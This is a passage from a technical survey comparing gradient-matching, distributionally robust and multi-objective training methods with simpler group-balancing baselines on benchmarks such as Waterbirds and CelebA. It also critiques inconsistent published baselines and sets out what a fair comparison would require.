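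$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\ell_i-\gamma\sum_{i\neq j}\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j.$$

The gradient of an inner product involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Fish avoids them by training a copy of the model on one domain after another and then moving the original part of the way towards the copy. Suppose that the copy takes a step of size $\eta$ on domain 1 and then one on domain 2. The first step has already changed domain 2's gradient. To second order in $\eta$, averaging over the two possible orders gives a total movement of

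$$-\eta\,(\nabla\ell_1+\nabla\ell_2)+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(\nabla\ell_1\cdot\nabla\ell_2).$$

The first term is ordinary training, and the second raises the inner product. An older method, MLDG, splits the training domains into two sets and, according to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), also essentially maximises the inner product of their gradients.

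Two other methods use different measures of agreement. AND-mask sets a component of the gradient to zero when its sign differs between domains. In the two-group example, the gradients $(-1,-2)$ and $(-1,1)$ have opposite signs in the second entry, so masking leaves a step along $(1,0)$, the same as MGDA's. A network's parameters rarely separate so neatly into core and spurious ones. The second method, from *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery*, adapts PCGrad to image domains.

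The other method, *Fishr* (2021), computes the variance of the per-example gradients in each domain and penalises differences between these variances. It does this because matching only average gradients can miss disagreement within a domain. If half of a domain's examples have a gradient of 1 and half have −1, the average is zero, just as in a domain where every gradient is zero.

The causal argument for matching gradients is that a model whose predictions depend only on the causes of the label should have the same gradients in every domain. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* proves this for a particular family of domains. However, equal gradients do not prove that a model ignores spurious features.

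Gradients can have the same sign in every training domain and still increase the weight on a spurious feature. This happens in both domains of the two-feature case, so AND-mask keeps that part of the update. Colour likewise helps predict the label in both training domains of Colored MNIST. When models were selected by training-domain accuracy, Fishr scored 9.9% on the test domain, almost exactly what a classifier using only colour would get.

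Maximising the inner product also favours long gradients, which usually mean a poor fit. In the one-parameter example, with losses of $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, the Fish objective is $(2-4\gamma)(\theta^2-\theta)+1$ if the pair is counted once. For $\gamma$ below 0.5, the best $\theta$ is 0.5, the same as without the inner product. For $\gamma$ above 0.5, the objective falls without limit as $\theta$ moves away from both groups' optima.

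Evidence that Fish aligns domain gradients as intended is mixed. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* tracked the cosine between domain gradients on a synthetic dataset and five WILDS datasets, and at the end of training it was always higher with Fish than with average-loss training. But Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, found that the angles between Fish's updates and the domain gradients fluctuated widely on Colored MNIST and PACS, with no significant improvement over average-loss training. They attribute this to training on one domain after another. Fish's accuracy results on WILDS are also mixed, with a gain of 2.3 points on FMoW and a loss of nearly 20 on RxRx1.

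To prevent the fluctuation, Do and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each domain from the same starting point, then combine the resulting parameter changes. They use essentially the same combination rule as CAGrad, but apply it to these changes instead of gradients. The combined change stays close to the average while favouring the domain that gains least. They report competitive results on DomainBed. Their bound on the loss in a new domain assumes that the domain lies within the convex hull of the training domains, so it does not apply to the Colored MNIST test.

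### Guarding against a wider set of distributions

Recent methods train models to be robust to a wider set of distributions. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 test such methods on neural networks, but only Jeong and colleagues evaluate on domains absent from training.

**Uncertainty within each group.** Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, surround each group's training data with a ball of nearby distributions. They measure distance by the Wasserstein metric, which is based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A group's loss becomes the worst loss within its ball, and Group DRO then minimises the largest of these losses. Finding the worst distribution exactly is impractical for a network, so the algorithm shifts each training example in the direction that raises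 its loss, with a penalty on the distance moved. It then uses the shifted examples to update the group weights and the model.

The experiment used a network with two small hidden layers to predict income from census data. Race and income defined six groups, and the training and test sets differed in their distribution of education.

| Training | Mean accuracy of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
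| Average loss | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with uncertainty in each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

The 5.2-point gain on the worst group is about twice its standard error over ten runs. When Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test set from 10% to 90%, worst-group accuracy stayed at 60% to 63%, compared with 40% to 45% for Group DRO. All six groups appeared in training, so these shifts involve only known groups. The method could cover a new group only if that group were close to the training data.

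**Several expert heads.** Jeong and colleagues' method, MEDRO, gives each training domain its own final classifier, or head, on top of shared features. If $R_{ij}$ is the loss of head $i$ on data from domain $j$, training minimises

$$\sum_i R_{ii}+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{ij}.$$

The first term keeps each head good at its own domain, and the second improves the worst head-domain pair. By default, the trained model averages the heads' outputs, since nobody knows which head suits a new example.

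Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set, because $m$ domains give $m^2$ losses instead of $m$, but the data still come from the same $m$ domains. Cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so the averaged model's loss on any mixture of these domains is at most the largest $R_{ij}$. This guarantee does not extend to new domains.

The results on new domains are nevertheless good:

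| Test | Average-loss training | Group DRO | MEDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 84.2% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 31.0 | 23.9 | 31.5 |
| PovertyMap, worst group | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The baselines come from earlier papers, which makes the 19-point lead over Group DRO on Camelyon17 hard to interpret. The average-loss baseline on that dataset is a network pretrained on ImageNet, and MEDRO beats it by 3.6 points. HeckmanDG, a method that models how examples are selected for the training sample, does about as well as MEDRO on all three datasets. On eight benchmarks for subpopulation shift, Group DRO with several heads averaged 67.8% on the worst group, compared with 67.4% for ordinary Group DRO and 69.5% for MEDRO, so extra heads alone do not explain MEDRO's gain on these benchmarks.

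**Distributionally robust multi-objective optimisation.** Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping*, keep a separate objective for each task or domain but make each one robust. Objective $i$ becomes

$$\phi_i(\theta)=\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_i(\theta)]-\lambda D(Q,P_i),$$

where $P_i$ is the original data distribution, $Q$ is a shifted one and $D$ measures the difference between them. A model is robustly Pareto optimal if it is Pareto optimal for these $\phi_i$. La Torre and Rocca had proposed a similar definition in 2024 for convex losses, without a practical algorithm.

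The experiments use the $\chi^2$ divergence for $D$. If no example's loss is more than $2\lambda$ below the mean, the robust objective then simplifies to

$$\phi_i=\text{mean loss}+\frac{\text{variance of the losses}}{4\lambda}.$$

Training therefore gives more weight to the examples with high losses in each domain, which may help a minority group even without group labels. But the $\chi^2$ divergence is infinite for any $Q$ that includes examples impossible under $P_i$, so this reweighting cannot guard against kinds of example that are missing from the training data.

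Yang and colleagues give two versions of MGDA for these objectives. The first estimates the robust losses in an inner loop and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of Pareto stationarity. The second updates everything together, limits the length of each update and uses large batches, which reduces this to the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks on three problems. On overlapping handwritten digits, the second version was more accurate than the other methods at every strength of adversarial attack. On eight CelebA attributes, treated as separate tasks, its balanced accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for MoCo and 86.9% for MGDA. All the methods compared minimised the same robust objectives, so the results compare optimisers and do not show that the robust objectives beat ordinary losses.

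The third problem was Office-31, which has three sources of images. Each source was one objective, and all three were used for both training and testing. Accuracy on the worst source was 79.1% for the second version, 78.8% for MoCo and 78.2% for MGDA. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 449 images from that source. If that was the size, the second version classified only one more image correctly than MoCo.

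## Comparison with simpler ways of balancing groups

A multi-objective method is worth its extra computation only if it beats simpler ways of using the same group labels. The four in common use are group-balanced sampling, fixed reweighting, subsampling and last-layer retraining. None of them computes or compares per-group gradients.

### Sampling, weighting and discarding

Group-balanced sampling picks a group uniformly at random, then an example from that group. Fixed reweighting draws examples as usual but multiplies each one's loss by a constant, which is larger for smaller groups. If the constant for group $g$ is $n/(K n_g)$, both methods have the same average gradient, which is the gradient of the mean group loss.

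Reweighting produces noisier gradients than balanced sampling. On Waterbirds, it multiplies the loss of each image of a waterbird on land by about 21, so the group contributes a great deal to batches that include its images and nothing to the rest. With balanced sampling, the group makes up about a quarter of every batch.

Reweighting can also give groups unequal weights. Piratla and colleagues set each group's weight in proportion to $\exp(C/\sqrt{n_g})$ and tuned $C$ between 0 and 20. On Waterbirds, $C=0$ gives every group 25% of the weight, while $C=20$ gives waterbirds on land 66%. This reweighting baseline reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, higher than their own run of Group DRO.

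Subsampling discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) still found that subsampling performed about as well as Group DRO on both image datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
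|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 70.0 ± 2.3% | 45.0 ± 1.5% | 58.2 ± 2.8% |
| Subsampling | 86.9 ± 2.3% | 86.1 ± 1.9% | 64.7 ± 7.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.7 ± 0.6% | 86.3 ± 1.1% | 69.4 ± 0.9% |
| Progressive Data Expansion | 90.3 ± 0.3% | 91.0 ± 0.4% | 71.5 ± 0.5% |

Subsampling gives lower average accuracy than Group DRO, 89.2% against 93.2% on Waterbirds. Progressive Data Expansion (PDE) recovers some of this by training on the balanced subset first and then adding the discarded images a few at a time. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% after the first stage and 90.3% at the end. Adding 50 images at a time instead of 10 lowered the final figure to 88.1%. Accuracy soon fell when the researchers reset the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients, after the first stage. In these runs, PDE beat Group DRO by 2 to 5 points using only a sampling schedule.

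Subsampling works badly when the smallest group is tiny. On UrbanCars images where both background and object conflict with the class, Kim and colleagues measured 64.8% accuracy for subsampling and 80.0% for fixed upweighting.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied versions of these methods that balance classes instead of groups, and so need no labels for the spurious attribute. They trained networks without early stopping until the networks fitted the data almost perfectly. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under oversampling and upweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to the networks memorising the minority group in the smaller class. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

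Balancing the classes by discarding data from the larger one helped on CelebA, because it kept every blond man. It hurt on Waterbirds, where it removes about 70% of the landbirds and leaves roughly 56 of the 184 shown on water. Discarding part of the larger class and then oversampling the smaller one did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method trains a network on the average loss, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on group-balanced data. Its results depend heavily on where the balanced data come from:

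| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |

One likely reason is that the network has memorised the minority training images, so its features separate those images more cleanly than new ones. The validation set also supplies more minority examples. On Waterbirds, it has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Most other methods use the validation images only to choose settings, so part of the advantage comes from additional labelled data.

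Last-layer retraining also needs a network that has already learned features relevant to the class. On MultiCelebA, where two attributes correlate with the class, the training-set version reached 28.5% on the hardest group, compared with 78.7% for fixed upweighting. With CLIP on Waterbirds, Phan and colleagues list last-layer retraining at 63.9% with a ResNet-50 and 65.9% with a ViT-L/14, while Group DRO reached 73.7% and 90.8%.

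### Why published baselines disagree

Three papers that propose multi-objective methods report Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 85.0%, 86.7% and 89.9%. Their own methods score 88.9%, 93.5% and 91.8%. The baselines vary even more in other papers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists Group DRO at 78.6%, a figure taken from *Change is Hard*.

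| Where the Group DRO figures appear | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, own runs | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) and Kim and colleagues | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| PDE paper, own runs; Phan and colleagues, copied | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Piratla and colleagues, own runs | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Park and colleagues, copied | 78.6% | 89.0% |

The range on Waterbirds is 12.8 points, nearly twice the largest lead that any of the three papers reports over Group DRO. No source reports consistently low figures, since the one with the lowest figure on Waterbirds has the highest on CelebA. Reported figures for other methods vary too. Just Train Twice, which upweights the examples that a first model got wrong, scores 86.7% on Waterbirds in Phan and colleagues' table and 83.8% in Kim and colleagues'.

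**Copied figures.** Phan and colleagues' Group DRO row matches the PDE paper's, including the standard deviations. Kim and colleagues' row matches the one in *Correct-N-Contrast* just as exactly. Their figures for average-loss training and upweighting match those of Sagawa and colleagues, who reported a higher Group DRO result on Waterbirds, 91.4%. Against that original result, the three leads change from 3.9, 6.8 and 1.9 points to −2.5, 2.1 and 0.4.

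Copying results from other papers also mixes two kinds of average accuracy. Piratla and colleagues average over all test images, which gives 85.2% for average-loss training on Waterbirds. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data gives about 97%. Phan and colleagues list CGD's 91.3%, computed the first way, next to baselines computed the second way, so CGD's average accuracy looks worse than it is.

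*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* gives the most direct evidence that tuning matters. Group DRO reached 86.7% on Waterbirds with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 1. With both set to 0.01, it reached 77.3%, which is 9.4 points lower and a larger difference than any of the three leads. The paper's explanation is that group-balanced batches let a fast-learning network fit the small groups almost at once, after which majority images supply most of the gradient.

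Tuning does not fully explain the differences between reported results. Piratla and colleagues followed Sagawa and colleagues' training procedure, searched over learning rate and weight decay, and tuned the adjustment for group size, yet their Group DRO result was 6.4 points below the original.

The methods also differ in how many settings there are to tune. Kim and colleagues' search space has nine learning rates for the network, nine for the group weights, five weight decays and four update intervals, which makes 1,620 combinations. Fixed upweighting uses only the network's learning rate and the weight decay, which makes 45.

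**Model selection.** Phan and colleagues plotted their own Group DRO runs, in which minority-group accuracy peaked at about 91% but was about 88% at the checkpoint selected by validation accuracy. The validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 90% on that group has a standard error of 2.6 points, and validation cannot reliably rank settings that differ by two points. Kim and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to select models for every method except average-loss training. This probably exaggerates the gains over that baseline.

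**Backbone.** The 93.5% comes from a prompt-tuned vision transformer, and the same balancing rule reached 91.9% on a ResNet-50. Plain prompt tuning of the transformer on the average loss reached 64.4%, so the transformer alone does not solve the problem. If the printed figures are correct, 1.6 points of the 6.8-point lead over Group DRO come from the change of network, 4.7 from the choice of baseline and 0.5 from everything else. If the paper swapped the ResNet-50's worst-group and average figures, the 0.5 becomes −0.5.

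### Fixed weights in multi-task learning

Two studies in 2022 raised a similar objection to multi-objective methods in multi-task learning. In one, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues minimised the plain sum of the task losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training. On image tasks, including the 40 CelebA attributes, and on simulated robot control, this approach matched or beat specialised methods such as MGDA and PCGrad while using less memory and computation.

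They suggest that many specialised methods work partly as regularisers. MGDA, for example, can stop at a Pareto stationary point before it has minimised the sum of the losses, which can limit overfitting as early stopping does.

Kurin and colleagues kept the weights equal, whereas Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues varied them in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, with experiments on machine translation and vision tasks. They trained models with many different fixed weights to trace the available trade-offs, then checked whether specialised methods could do better than these models on one task without doing worse on another. They found no such improvement, and warned that poorly tuned baselines can make specialised methods look better than they are.

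The main theoretical reply is *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023). It shows that, in linear networks with one hidden layer, fixed weights generally cannot reach every Pareto-optimal model when the hidden layer has fewer units than there are tasks. The models they miss tend to be the balanced ones, like the earlier example with losses of (0.6, 0.6). In the paper's experiments, specialised methods found balanced solutions that fixed weights did not.

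Searching for good fixed weights also takes more training runs as the number of objectives grows. With $K$ objectives there are $K-1$ free weights, so a grid of ten values for each needs 10 runs for two objectives and 1,000 for four. An adaptive method sets its weights within a single run, although it usually has settings of its own to tune.

### Whether the critique applies to group losses

The theoretical reply is weaker for groups. Groups share one classification task, so a single model can in principle fit them all, as Kim and colleagues point out, and then there is no balanced trade-off to miss. The reply matters more when a strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, as in most successful Group DRO runs.

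The empirical finding may also not transfer. The multi-task studies mostly measured performance on tasks with plenty of data, whereas worst-group accuracy can depend on a few dozen training images, which a network soon memorises. A fixed weight that helps early in training may do harm later, as in the collapses that LaBonte and colleagues observed, and an adaptive method can respond by changing the weight.

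Multi-objective methods have outperformed equal weights, but by varying amounts. On MultiCelebA, MGDA scored about three points higher than equal weights, although it is not entirely clear which groups the equal-weights run used. On MetaShift, Phan and colleagues' balancing rule gained 14.1 points over equal weights with a ResNet-50 but only 2.3 with the prompt-tuned transformer, where equal weights had already improved on average-loss training by 9.7 points.

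However, equal weights are an untuned baseline. Piratla and colleagues made the comparison fairer by tuning $C$. CGD beat their fixed weights by 2.0 points on Waterbirds, 5.7 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI. But their formula barely changes the weights on the larger datasets. On CelebA, raising $C$ from 0 to 20 increases the weight on blond men only from 25% to 34%, whereas Group DRO can give one group nearly all the weight. A wider search might close some of the gap. Martinez and colleagues' minimax Pareto method, which searches for good fixed weights, beat equal sampling by 5.8 points on the intensive-care data.

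The critique's point about weak baselines clearly applies to Waterbirds and CelebA. With a ResNet-50, none of the three multi-objective methods beats the best published Group DRO result on either dataset by more than about 2.5 points. The stronger claim, that tuned fixed weights do equally well, is untested for group losses because none of these papers tries a wide range of weights. That claim seems most likely to fail when there are several spurious attributes, since Kim and colleagues' method beat fixed upweighting by 7.6 points on the hardest UrbanCars images, compared with 3.8 points on Waterbirds.

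### Current results

The table lists worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50. SCER, Park and colleagues' method, adds two terms to the worst-group loss. One discourages the final layer from using differences between backgrounds within a class, and the other encourages it to use differences between classes on the same background.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 86.9% | 86.1% |
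| Fixed reweighting, tuned $C$ | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Last-layer retraining, validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO, best published figure | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| CGD | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Balancing rule (Phan and colleagues) | 91.9% | 91.4% |

Multi-objective methods are among the best on both datasets but not clearly ahead. Last-layer retraining leads on Waterbirds, helped by extra labelled data, and SCER ties with the balancing rule on CelebA. Many of the gaps are within sampling error. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so 90% accuracy on that group has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The prompt-tuned transformer's 93.5% and 92.0% are higher than anything in the table, but they come from a different network.

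Recent comparisons leave out multi-objective methods, so they do little to show how these methods rank against simpler ones. Park and colleagues' main image comparison, for example, includes none. It does show that a method that does well on Waterbirds and CelebA may not do well on other datasets. In their own runs on MetaShift, PDE reached 78.1% accuracy on the worst group, below the 82.6% reached by average-loss training.

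Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproduction also has no multi-objective method, but compares Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a network's predictions. The researchers deliberately kept data scarce and left the spurious correlation in the validation set, as might happen in medicine. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited images to the training data to break the correlation. Model selection became unreliable because the validation set had so few minority examples. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, instead of training with it from the start, so their results may understate how well Group DRO can perform.

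Other recent work uses no group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers which examples belong to minority groups from their distance to the class average in a trained network's features. It then learns a linear transformation that suppresses the spurious features, and retrains the classifier. It reports an average gain of 20 points in worst-group accuracy over average-loss training, with a few minutes of computation.

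Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. LaBonte and colleagues also tested Swin, a vision transformer, and Phan and colleagues tested a vision transformer and CLIP. Tests on text mostly use BERT or its smaller version, DistilBERT, as classifiers. CGD's text results, which matched Group DRO's, come from DistilBERT. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Phan and colleagues report text experiments. GRAIN's tests included seven-billion-parameter language models, but only with random groups.

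### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would run average-loss training, the four simple methods, Group DRO and several multi-objective methods in the same code, under the same conditions:

- **Grouping.** Every method that uses groups should train on the same ones, first by class and attribute and then with Kim and colleagues' merged groups. Otherwise a gain from the grouping looks like a gain from the optimiser.
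- **Backbone.** Each comparison should start from the same pretrained network and train the same parameters. A ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a language model would cover more than the current evidence does.
- **Tuning budget.** Each method should get the same number of trials, such as the 50 random settings that Idrissi and colleagues used. For fixed reweighting, the group weights should be among the settings, with a range wide enough to give any one group most of the weight.
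- **Selection rule.** The same validation score should choose the settings and stopping point for every method, including average-loss training. If last-layer retraining learns from validation images, the other methods should get those images for training too.
- **Compute.** The total should include tuning and any repeated training. On Waterbirds, PDE needed the equivalent of 9 passes through the data and Group DRO 92, while MoDo uses three batches per step. A cheaper method could spend the difference on more trials.

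The test set also needs enough minority examples. If two classifiers disagree on 8% of the 642 waterbirds on land, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 1.1 percentage points, so even a two-point lead could be chance. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many waterbirds on land.
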